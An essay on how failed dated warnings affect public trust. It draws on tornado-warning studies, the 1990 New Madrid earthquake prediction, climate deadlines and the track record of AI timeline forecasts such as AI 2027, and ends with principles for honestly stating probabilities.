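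Tornado warnings are useful for studying the effects of false alarms because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false. A warning is right about one time in four, close to the one-in-five chance that Ord gives to transformative AI in the next five years. But the standard tornado warning tells people to take shelter without giving the odds that a tornado will come.

People may stop listening to forecasters whose warnings turn out to be false, which researchers call the false-alarm or cry-wolf effect. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They measured each area's false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries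 by 14–32%.

Those effects are large, and they concern real deaths rather than questionnaire answers. But casualty records don't show who heard a warning or how they responded. Areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast could also differ from other areas in ways the analysis didn't account for.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents of 17 areas within about a month of severe weather there. When asked to rate how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10, 64.8% of respondents answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that a county's actual ratio did not predict what its residents believed about it.

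But the actual false alarm ratio did predict what residents had done. For each extra percentage point of false alarms, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 2% lower. With a 20-point difference, those odds were about a third lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were more than 60% lower.

It is hard to see how a false-alarm rate could change people's behaviour without changing what they believe about the rate. Perhaps people lose the habit of sheltering without keeping count of false alarms. The way Trainor and colleagues calculated the rate could also explain the result. They averaged each county's rate over three years, including the year of the storm in question. A confirmed tornado would lower that rate and also give people an obvious reason to shelter. Only about 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and the researchers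 urge significant caution about this result.

A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%. Their guesses were almost uncorrelated with the actual false alarm ratios, and the actual ratios did not predict whether people had taken protective action.

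People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, which Lim and colleagues call counterintuitive. One explanation is that people who shelter every time are the ones who notice when nothing happens, in which case the sheltering explains the belief. A weakness in the study also makes its null result less surprising. For about 30% of respondents, every recent tornado warning in their county had been false, and most other counties had high false alarm ratios too, so it is hard to tell from the survey how people would act if false alarms were less frequent.

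Other results are just as mixed. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and linked lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found the opposite of their own result. In that survey, people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. Older research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect.

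The evidence suggests that false alarms probably do some harm, at least when there are many of them, but people don't count them accurately or lose trust in proportion to their number. An AI forecaster can't safely assume that one failed date will destroy public trust, or that the public won't notice it.

People's attitude to the forecaster also seems to matter. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described an event that failed to develop as predicted, which could be an honest mistake. Another 35% described a warning given without good reason, and a few of them thought the forecasters had lied. Respondents who trusted their local weather providers also thought false alarms were rarer. If people judge AI forecasters the same way, those who already suspect hype will see a missed date as further proof of it, while sympathetic readers may give it little weight.

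False alarms also do not necessarily make people angry. In a survey by Lim and colleagues, people reported much more relief and gratitude when a tornado warning proved false than during the warning, and no more anger. About 58% thought a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% said it would also make them more critical. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, so their answers may be too favorable.

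Even a strong or accurate warning does not guarantee a response. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) notes that 40% of residents ignored orders to evacuate before Hurricane Ike in 2008, although officials had warned them of "certain death". In 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, after timely and accurate warnings. Some researchers think that earlier false alarms had slowed the response in Joplin. Even if they did, a forecaster's record is not the only thing that affects whether people act.

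### Fewer false alarms mean more misses

A forecaster can avoid false alarms by warning only when the danger is very probable, but will then miss more real events. LeClerc measured both errors in a laboratory game. Students managed a road maintenance company through 60 winter nights, deciding each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. Not salting cost $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing and nothing otherwise. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing temperatures was above 20%.

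A computer advised some players to salt whenever the chance of frost reached 10%, and others only when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. Frost came on 18 of the 60 nights. The first three columns of the table give LeClerc's design, and the other two follow from it.

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Total cost of following the advice |
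|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

The best policy gave a false alarm on 29 nights out of 60. Raising the threshold from 20% to 40% removed 21 of these but added nine misses. Each miss cost five times as much as salting, so the players who followed the advice ended up worse off. A good warning system for a serious danger will often give false alarms, because they do less harm than misses. People who judge it only by its false alarms will push it towards missing more real dangers.

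The players trusted the advice more when it produced fewer false alarms. Their average trust on a six-point scale rose from 2.33 at the lowest threshold to 2.76 at the highest, 40%. But they followed the advice most closely at the two middle thresholds and less closely at 40%, where misses were common, so people can evidently trust a forecaster more while acting on the forecasts less.

Telling players the chance of frost helped them more than reducing false alarms did. Among those whose computer used the 20% threshold, the average expected cost of a night's decision was $1,050 with the advice alone and $991 with the advice and a probability. Always following the advice would have cost $920. Players who saw the probability also followed the advice more often. Raising the threshold to 30% instead had no significant effect on players' decisions, trust or obedience. The published version, *The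 Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), draws the same conclusion and adds that very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found something similar in a game that didn't involve weather. In each of 100 rounds, players either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. Some players saw the probability of the loss, some a flat recommendation, some both and some neither. A flat recommendation worked better than a probability when it matched what players would sensibly have done without a forecast, but worse when the forecast called for a change of course.

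Bolton and Katok attribute this to the cry-wolf effect. An unqualified instruction to change course sounds certain, so players lost trust in it when the danger did not appear. Giving both the probability and the recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the experts had reached the recommendation did not seem to be an adequate substitute for giving the probability.

People who warn about early AI usually want others to change course, since most governments and households are not preparing for it. The results of these games therefore support stating the chance and the recommended action together. Experiments with real warning formats also support this. For example, *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which people understood the danger better and trusted the forecast more when warnings included probabilities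 than when they showed only an outline of the threatened area.

### Why AI is not like a tornado

Players in a road-salting game that lasts 60 nights can learn that a 30% forecast comes true about three times in ten. People who live with tornado warnings can learn some of this too. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys averaged about a dozen warnings in five years, and each was over quickly. A forecast that AI will probably surpass humans by 2027 takes years to resolve, and nobody will see it repeated often enough to learn how often "probably" turns out to be right. It is more like a single dated warning of a rare disaster, such as the prediction of an earthquake on the New Madrid fault.

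The public may not see AI warnings as separate. Different people have issued them, with different dates and milestones, but a reader who remembers only that "they" keep predicting superintelligence may treat the warnings as one series of false alarms. The cry-wolf effect could then begin before any individual forecaster has missed a date, as Krishnan's reaction to GPT-5 suggests.

Weather forecasters can also rebuild trust in ways that AI forecasters cannot. They forecast every day, most people know somebody who has been through a bad storm, and nobody disputes that such storms happen. Nobody has yet lived through the arrival of transformative AI. The closest substitute is a record of smaller predictions, such as those for 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded, but few members of the public will read it.

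The rules for scoring tornado warnings work badly for AI forecasts. A warning counts as false if the tornado comes at a different time from the one predicted. By that standard, a forecast of AGI in 2027 would be a false alarm if AGI came in 2029, although most of the preparations it had prompted would still be useful. People can leave their shelters when a tornado warning expires, but the danger from AI may be closer than before when a predicted date passes.

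The precautions differ as well. Going to the basement takes a few minutes, and people know that it works. They don't know whether a pause in AI development would work, and it could last several years, so the gratitude in the tornado surveys may not carry over to AI.

The laboratory experiments on wording measured trust only in the forecaster who had been wrong. They did not test Yudkowsky's worry that a missed date would also discredit other people. Research on tornado warnings offers little evidence on this either, because a single official service issues the warnings.

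## Dated warnings that failed, and AI forecasts that missed in both directions

In 1990 a business consultant named Iben Browning forecast a major earthquake in the American Midwest for a particular day, but none occurred. A sociologist surveyed local people before and after that day, which provides some evidence of how the failed forecast affected their fear of earthquakes, a real danger in the region.

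### The earthquake forecast for 3 December 1990

The New Madrid fault zone, in southeast Missouri and the neighbouring states, produced three very large earthquakes in the winter of 1811–12. Iben Browning, who had a doctorate in zoology and no training in seismology, believed that unusually strong tides could set off earthquakes where the rock was already under strain. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) gives his forecast as a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 on 2 or 3 December 1990, plus or minus two days. Seismologists put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any two-day period at about 1 in 60,000.

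Browning claimed to have predicted the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but a recording of his talk showed he had said only that several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more would probably occur "around the world" at about that time. Roughly two earthquakes of that size occur every week. But David Stewart, a geophysicist who ran the earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University, vouched for Browning's record and compared him to a batter who had already hit several home runs. His support allowed journalists to present the forecast as one side of a scientific dispute.

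Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million on earthquake insurance. State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day in the state before the date and about 50 a day after it. Schools closed on 3 December, keeping up to 40,000 Missouri pupils at home, and about 30 television and radio trucks parked in New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people.

Browning had given only even odds of an earthquake, but people behaved as though they expected one. Their precautions were reasonable at those odds, since a parent who really faces a 50% chance of a destructive earthquake on Monday should keep the children at home. The mistake was to rely on the 50%. Many people didn't fully believe the forecast and said they were taking precautions "just in case". Shops, churches and emergency agencies handed out survival guides that seldom mentioned that seismologists rejected the forecast, and Spence and colleagues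 think the omission made it more credible. The director of public safety in Sikeston, Missouri, said that even if Browning was wrong he was doing "a great service", because people were finally listening.

Most seismologists hoped the forecast would be forgotten. A federal panel wrote its rebuttal in less than two weeks but did not release it until 18 October, after a small earthquake in September had made Browning look more believable. Scientists who spoke up earlier often said that nobody can predict earthquakes but that one is always possible, and people could take the second half to mean that Browning might be right. Memphis seemed calmer than other places. The university there sent out a rebuttal with its safety leaflets, and Spence and colleagues believe this helped, though they call it a subjective impression and one of them ran the Memphis centre.

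One quiet day could not refute Browning's forecast of even odds. Someone who had thought Browning and the seismologists equally likely to be right should still have given Browning about one chance in three of being right. But he had also given roughly even odds to large earthquakes in Tokyo and California on the same dates. If his odds were right and the three forecasts were independent, the chance that all would fail was about one in eight, so that person should have given him only about one chance in nine. Stewart had also reported that Browning was "virtually 100% certain" of a major earthquake somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or larger occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

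### Whether the failed date or the fading news changed minds

John Farley, a sociologist at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, ran four telephone surveys in St. Louis, Cape Girardeau and Sikeston. According to the Southeast Missourian (1998), 51% of the 582 people he surveyed in October 1990 thought an earthquake was "very likely" in the next 10 to 15 years. In February 1991, 34.6% did. By May 1993, fewer than 11% of respondents in St. Louis were "very concerned" about the risk, compared with 20% in Cape Girardeau and about a quarter in Sikeston.

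The fall between the first two surveys looks like a clear case of a bad forecast making people doubt a real danger. Browning's claim was about a few days in December, so its failure should hardly have affected anyone's estimate for the next 10 to 15 years. Yudkowsky fears roughly the same thing will happen to warnings about AI if 2027 passes without incident.

But the surveys lack a baseline. A grant summary on Grantome dates the first one to six weeks before the predicted earthquake, when the whole region was talking about it, so the fall from 51% to 34.6% may have been a return to normal after a temporary peak. Seismologists at the time put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within 15 to 30 years at about 50%, so people who stopped calling one "very likely" within 10 to 15 years may have moved closer to the scientists' view. Farley also found that news coverage of the earthquake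 risk dropped substantially after December 1990. Some people may have lost interest because they heard about the risk less often.

*Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California* (Turner, Nigg and colleagues, 1980) helps to separate these explanations. The study followed public opinion in Los Angeles after several warnings in 1976. One came from a scientist at the California Institute of Technology, who heavily qualified his prediction and later withdrew it. Another came from Henry Minturn, who forecast an earthquake for 20 December and falsely claimed to be a seismologist.

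Expectation of an early earthquake declined over the next two years, but the researchers doubted that most people felt they had lived through a false alarm. The decline was larger among people who had noticed less news and conversation about earthquakes, and among people who remembered a failed or withdrawn prediction, so those failures may have contributed too. Yet nineteen months after the date Minturn had predicted, half the respondents said they would take a self-educated amateur's prediction seriously.

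The Los Angeles media mostly ignored the passing of Minturn's date, whereas more than 200 news organisations sent reporters to New Madrid. A scenario with 2027 in its title is closer to the New Madrid case, because readers will know when the year has ended even without press coverage.

People also differ in how they react. Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, studied another group living through an earthquake prediction. Trust in the news reports rose for some people, fell for others, and stayed the same for the rest. About a year after Browning's date, one resident told the Southeast Missourian "I was through with it", while another said the forecast had never affected him.

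By 1998 many families had let their emergency supplies deteriorate, but local officials said cities and counties were better prepared than in 1990. New schools had to meet earthquake standards, and state law required drills in high-risk areas. William Allen, who had covered the story for the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, adds in *Earthquakes reinforce need for planning* that engineers strengthened hospitals and bridges and that Missouri set up a Seismic Safety Commission.

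The San Francisco earthquake and a federal report on likely losses in St. Louis were pushing officials the same way, so Browning doesn't deserve all the credit. But a building standard stays in force after people stop worrying. AI rules adopted during a scare could likewise outlast it, even if the predicted date that prompted them turns out wrong.

The failure also hurt others besides Browning. Stewart resigned as director of the earthquake centre within two weeks. The Southeast Missourian opinion piece *Browning, Stewart took us for ride with quake forecast* said the affair had damaged the centre and the university too. This modestly supports Yudkowsky's worry about harm to others. But the centre recovered, and it gave at least 98 talks to schools and other groups in fiscal 1998.

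### Climate deadlines

Browning's was a single forecast, but the public has heard dated warnings about the climate for half a century. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to 1970, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), from Carnegie Mellon University, where Rode and Fischbeck work. By the end of 2020, 48 of the forecasts had expired without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date.

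The record of 48 failures out of 48 is less damning than it sounds, because the most extreme of these forecasts could not have had any other record. As Rode says, truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure", because nobody would be left to record a success. The same is true of a forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but not of a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030, which people could see come true.

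Rode and Fischbeck also found that the predicted catastrophe was, on average, 22 years away in the 11 forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years away in the 68 made later. These averages hide a wide spread. Even if all 11 early forecasts had expired, at least 37 of the later ones must have expired too, and none of those can have looked more than about 20 years ahead. For the later average to reach 21 years, other forecasts must have had very distant deadlines.

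Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had fewer online search results. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of theirs, compared with less than half for everyone else, so the most visible forecasts tended to come from the least qualified people. That fits the argument that a bold date attracts attention, but fame probably explains some of the difference, since Prince Charles was among those who gave firm dates.

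Fischbeck compares these forecasters to the boy who cried wolf and says that after many failures he might not take the next forecast seriously. The public may react the same way, but he and Rode counted forecasts and search results and did not measure whether anybody had lost trust in climate science.

Some climate researchers object to deadlines even when the science behind them is sound. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require deep cuts in emissions by 2030, and campaigners turned this into "twelve years" to save the planet. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued in a 2019 commentary, *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, that the panel should openly challenge the slogan. Climate damage grows with each fraction of a degree of warming, so action will still be useful in 2031. But people who believed the slogan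 might give up by then, and doubters might announce that nothing had happened.

Campaigners can answer that governments work to deadlines and that voters can hold them to one. The commentary was an argument about rhetoric and did not test whether the slogan had changed anyone's beliefs, so it can't settle the dispute. The dispute matters for AI because people can confuse a deadline for acting with a forecast of arrival. If Jurkovic says that a pause may have to begin within a year, and a year passes with no pause and no catastrophe, many people will think he was wrong, even though he may not have been.

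### Early forecasts of human-level AI

Researchers began predicting when AI would arrive almost as soon as the field existed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

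Funding for AI fell sharply in the mid-1970s, when only the chess forecast had failed. Simon's twenty-year forecast ran until 1985, and Minsky's one-generation forecast ran until the 1990s. The dates therefore do not fit very well with the common explanation that such promises caused the cuts.

Officials had other reasons for the cuts. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had not achieved what its supporters had promised, but he also argued that its methods worked on toy problems and failed on real ones, where the number of possibilities grew too quickly. In the United States, Congress began pushing the Pentagon in 1969 towards research with a direct military use, which hurt basic research in other fields too. The promises probably made the cuts worse by giving officials a very high standard to judge AI by. If the field had promised less and produced the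 same results, it might still have lost much of its money.

Some recent forecasts were also too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and marked four as missed. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Amodei had forecast that AI would write 90% of code, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site is anonymous and makes its own rulings, some of which, such as the one on agents, depend heavily on definitions. It also chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

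The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That record alone would suggest slightly less than even odds for its latest prediction, "AGI 2027", but this is a crude estimate because AGI is a much larger event than most people would include in a list of predictions for the following year.

### Forecasts that expected too little

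Most forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake. The research group Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025, and the AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis. Most of the participants came from the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of all participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group expected fast progress.

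| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
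| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The test score forecasts were good overall, though slightly too low more often than too high. The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many participants had assumed it would double or triple.

Forecasters overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Some who gave especially high estimates expected job losses and safety worries to cause alarm. People who warn about AI may therefore expect the public to react much sooner than it does, even when they are roughly right about the technology.

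Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. One year of accurate forecasts can't show which group is right about AGI. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, could agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by more than a decade about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how well a high score predicts the ability to do a real job.

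Todd compared forecasts from more kinds of forecasters over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what company leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

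The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026, some 28 years earlier. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

These misses are more closely related than they look. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Because the new trend continued, they were too low on several tests at once. If progress had slowed again, they would have been too high on all those tests, and someone reviewing the forecasts in October 2026 might have blamed hype.

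Forecasters also did better on some questions about society. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd finds they were right. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points to weaker results elsewhere, including most of the political and cultural forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Nardo thinks AI's future will depend increasingly on politics and culture, which makes a good record on technical forecasts less useful. This limits forecasts of transformative AI in particular, because transformative AI is defined by its effects on society.

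So the record gives little support to the complaint that AI forecasters always raise false alarms. It doesn't show that AGI will arrive in 2027 either, since a forecaster can underestimate next year's test scores and still expect AGI too early. The public may still believe the complaint, because forecasts that are too early are easier to notice than forecasts that are too late. Anyone could see at the end of 2025 that Musk's date had passed, but when something arrives decades before its forecast date, no missed deadline draws attention to the error.

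### "Only the timing was off"

Forecasters who miss a date often say they were right about everything else. The psychologist Philip Tetlock became curious about experts in the 1980s, when respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected experts' political forecasts for years and described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) how they defended the ones that failed. Some said the event had almost happened, or an unforeseeable shock had prevented it. Others said they had erred on the safe side, or only the timing was wrong. Experts whose forecasts came true were much less inclined to ask whether they had been lucky.

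Any of these defences can be true. Seismologists used the regular history of earthquakes at Parkfield, California, to forecast another of about magnitude 6, most likely around 1988, and gave it a 95% chance of happening before 1993. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* describes how 1988 and the next five years passed without the earthquake. It came in 2004, at about the predicted size and in the predicted place.

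The seismologists were right about the danger at Parkfield, but they had given the earthquake a 95% chance of happening by 1993, and its absence was strong evidence against their timetable. Suppose a rival theory had given it only a 30% chance by then. A listener who initially thought the two theories equally likely should have given the seismologists' timetable about a 7% chance once the deadline passed, but had no reason to stop preparing for earthquakes there.

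LibreTexts compares waiting for an overdue prediction to come true with waiting for a bus that was due at noon. At twenty past, a man at the stop may decide that the bus must be about to arrive, or he may begin to doubt that it is coming. A forecaster who says that only the timing was off is reasoning in the first way and should be able to explain why. Evidence that AI was still advancing along the expected path would be a good reason, but the original expectation alone would not be.

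The defence is also fairer when the forecaster allowed for delay beforehand. If AGI arrives in 2029, Kokotajlo can cite his published median of 2028 and his team's grading of its smaller predictions, which showed events moving somewhat slower than in the scenario. Someone who announced AGI for 2027 without a range would have no such record to cite.

Even then, an error in timing is small only if people would have done the same things with the right date. Jurkovic expects superintelligence around 2028. If it comes in 2040, the slower measures he passed over may turn out to have been the better choice, and a student who gave up a PhD to work on the problem immediately will also have been harmed by the error. The same objection applies to forecasters who expect AI too late. A government that relied on a forecast of 2054 for advanced mathematical ability could be unprepared if AI reached it sooner,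 even though only the timing was wrong.

Some forecasters say instead that their warning worked. Prince Charles warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act, and gave a new date when the old one expired. This defence is fair if people acted in time and their action could plausibly have prevented the event. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast for 2027 assumed no deliberate slowdown, so they could likewise point to one if it happened. But if the leading companies carry on at full speed and no superhuman researcher appears, the forecasters will not have that excuse.

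The remaining defence of a failed warning is that it was a useful mistake, and the Sikeston official made that defence before Browning's date had arrived. It is reasonable for first-aid kits and safety drills, which are worth having whenever an earthquake comes, but it does not justify everything people did because of a forecast for one particular Monday. For example, the Peabody Hotel in Memphis, usually full at that time of year, was about 15% occupied.

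## What honest presentation requires, and which formats deliver it

A forecaster can mislead the public about AI without saying anything false, even if the date turns out to be right. If someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 publishes a story set in 2027, many readers will conclude that the author expects AGI by then. Whether the author has been honest depends on what they said, what the title or headline implied, and what they could foresee readers would conclude.

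### When a true statement misleads

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people can imply things they never say. In his best-known example, a professor recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that the student has excellent English and attends class regularly. Both statements are true, but the employer will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because a professor with anything better to report would have reported it. Readers interpret titles in a similar way. They assume that *AI 2027* names 2027 rather than 2029 for a reason, and the obvious reason is that 2027 was the expected year for AGI.

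Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implication by adding a sentence. *AI 2027* did this in its first footnote, which a commenter quotes in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. The team wrote that their median was "somewhat longer" than the date in the scenario, which was "something like our mode". That was accurate, but it could only help people who read the footnote and knew what a median and a mode were. The footnote also gave no numbers, and it used "somewhat longer" for both Kokotajlo's gap of one year and Lifland's gap of four. Most readers would have learned more from "We think this will probably take longer".

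Graphs can also mislead readers about where a forecast comes from. *AI 2027* included a curve showing how quickly AI would learn to handle longer coding tasks. One of the team later explained that it was a simplified curve chosen to roughly match the story, and that few runs of the team's timelines model looked like it. Readers could easily assume that the model had produced the curve. The team had meant to replace it but ran out of time, and agreed that they should at least have labelled it more clearly.

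Authors don't deserve blame for every misunderstanding, but they are more responsible for one that is easy to predict and prevent. Max Harms predicted this misunderstanding in his MIRI essay on the scenario. He expected people to look back on the scenario as too fast, mostly because they weren't used to reading forecasts, and wished the authors had warned of this more visibly. The note they added to the foreword in November 2025 was only a few sentences long, so an earlier warning would have taken little work.

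### Whether the most likely year is a fair choice

In the discussion under Ord's essay, a reader said it felt "a bit disingenuous" to set the scenario in the most likely year, although the two main authors' medians were 2028 and 2031. The reader would have chosen 2029 or 2030. One of the scenario's authors replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles is fair, as long as the author is open about it.

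This rule allows a wide range of years. In the invented forecast from the first section, the 15th percentile falls at the start of 2027 and the 85th in about 2041. Two people who accepted that forecast could publish "AI 2027" and "AI 2041" without breaking the rule, and the public would think they disagreed completely. The rule excludes years the author considers very improbable, but almost everything else depends on the disclosure.

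Another participant compared the scenario to planning a project. Someone may expect a project to take six months but list only four months of work when asked for the steps, because the other two are for delays nobody can name in advance. The four-month version is easier to follow and criticise, but most of the public is in the position of a manager who asks when the project will be finished and needs to hear "six months".

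The reader who had complained worried less about the authors' intentions than that, after 2027, many people would decide the forecasters were always wrong and miss the point of the warning. Randaly (2025) had made a similar objection in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, a week after AI 2027 was published. Randaly wrote that, by the authors' own estimates, events would falsify their warning "immediately before it is needed", and saw no reason to tell a confident, precise story that its authors did not believe.

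Lifland replied that every author's most likely year for a superhuman coder was roughly 2027, and that each saw at least about a 20% chance of one by then. Kokotajlo put the chance at nearly 50%. Lifland asked what had made the story seem confident, since the team had included caveats in many places, and Randaly conceded that "precise" would have been a better word. But Lifland sympathised with the worry about credibility and said the team perhaps should have moved the story's dates later after all.

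Using 2027 in the title is defensible because the authors did think it was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive. But the title is unclear, because readers are more likely to take it to mean that AGI will probably have arrived by then.

### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the underlying problem in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said scientists must tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of disaster, and for that they need public support and media coverage. So, he said, "we have to offer up scary scenarios", make simple, dramatic statements, and say little about doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and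 being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

Critics often quote the line about scary scenarios and leave out the ending. The economist Julian Simon went further and attributed to Schneider the sentence "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider never said. Simon withdrew that sentence, but Schneider (1996) complained that even the corrected quotation was out of context. Schneider had been objecting to a style of journalism that leaves no time to cover both the dangers and the doubts.

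Schneider's full statement does not recommend exaggeration. Still, "we have to" is an unfortunate way to describe something one disapproves of, and his hope of being both effective and honest doesn't explain how to do it. His practical advice is more useful. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and often used games of chance himself. A forecaster who gives AGI about a 17% chance of arriving by some date could compare it to rolling a six with one die. He also advised scientists to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them.

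*AI 2027* followed the second piece of advice closely, but people still misunderstood it. So publishing the details somewhere is not enough if the part everyone sees gives the wrong impression.

Schneider also urged scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" depends on values. They should also say which of their probabilities are subjective. Forecasts of AGI are largely subjective, even when a model produces them, because someone has to choose the model's assumptions.

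The climatologist Judith Curry (2011) objected that the bind arises only when scientists try to influence the public and policy, not when they discuss their latest findings with the media. She is right that campaigning makes the temptation stronger, but a scientist with twenty seconds on television has to leave out most of the caveats even when only reporting findings. Her distinction would not help most people who warn about AI, since they openly try to influence policy. According to Stanford University's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* (2001), Schneider told a seminar that most people twenty years earlier would have called a "scientific advocate" a contradiction in terms. He thought people had since become more tolerant, up to a point.

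### How much evidence a warning needs

Schneider's advice leaves open how sure a scientist should be before warning the public at all. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that it depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to judge when it is strong enough to accept one. We should demand more evidence before declaring that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before declaring that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake "inductive risk".

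Suppose a false alarm does harm F, and silence before a real danger does harm M. If the chance of the danger is p, silence does p × M of harm on average and a warning does (1 − p) × F. Warning is better when p is greater than F/(F + M). That threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal, and 10% if silence would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

The calculation can justify warning people about a 10% chance of disaster, but not calling the disaster "likely". Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, later argued similarly that scientists may consider the consequences of error when deciding how much evidence to demand, but may not treat those consequences as evidence.

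Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. For AI, this is mostly good advice, because forecasters disagree with the public, and with each other, about how much harm a false alarm would do. Yudkowsky would count the damage to other people's credibility, while a student who gave up a PhD would count the lost training. A forecaster who publishes "20%" rather than only "prepare now" lets readers decide for themselves whether the probability is high enough to act on.

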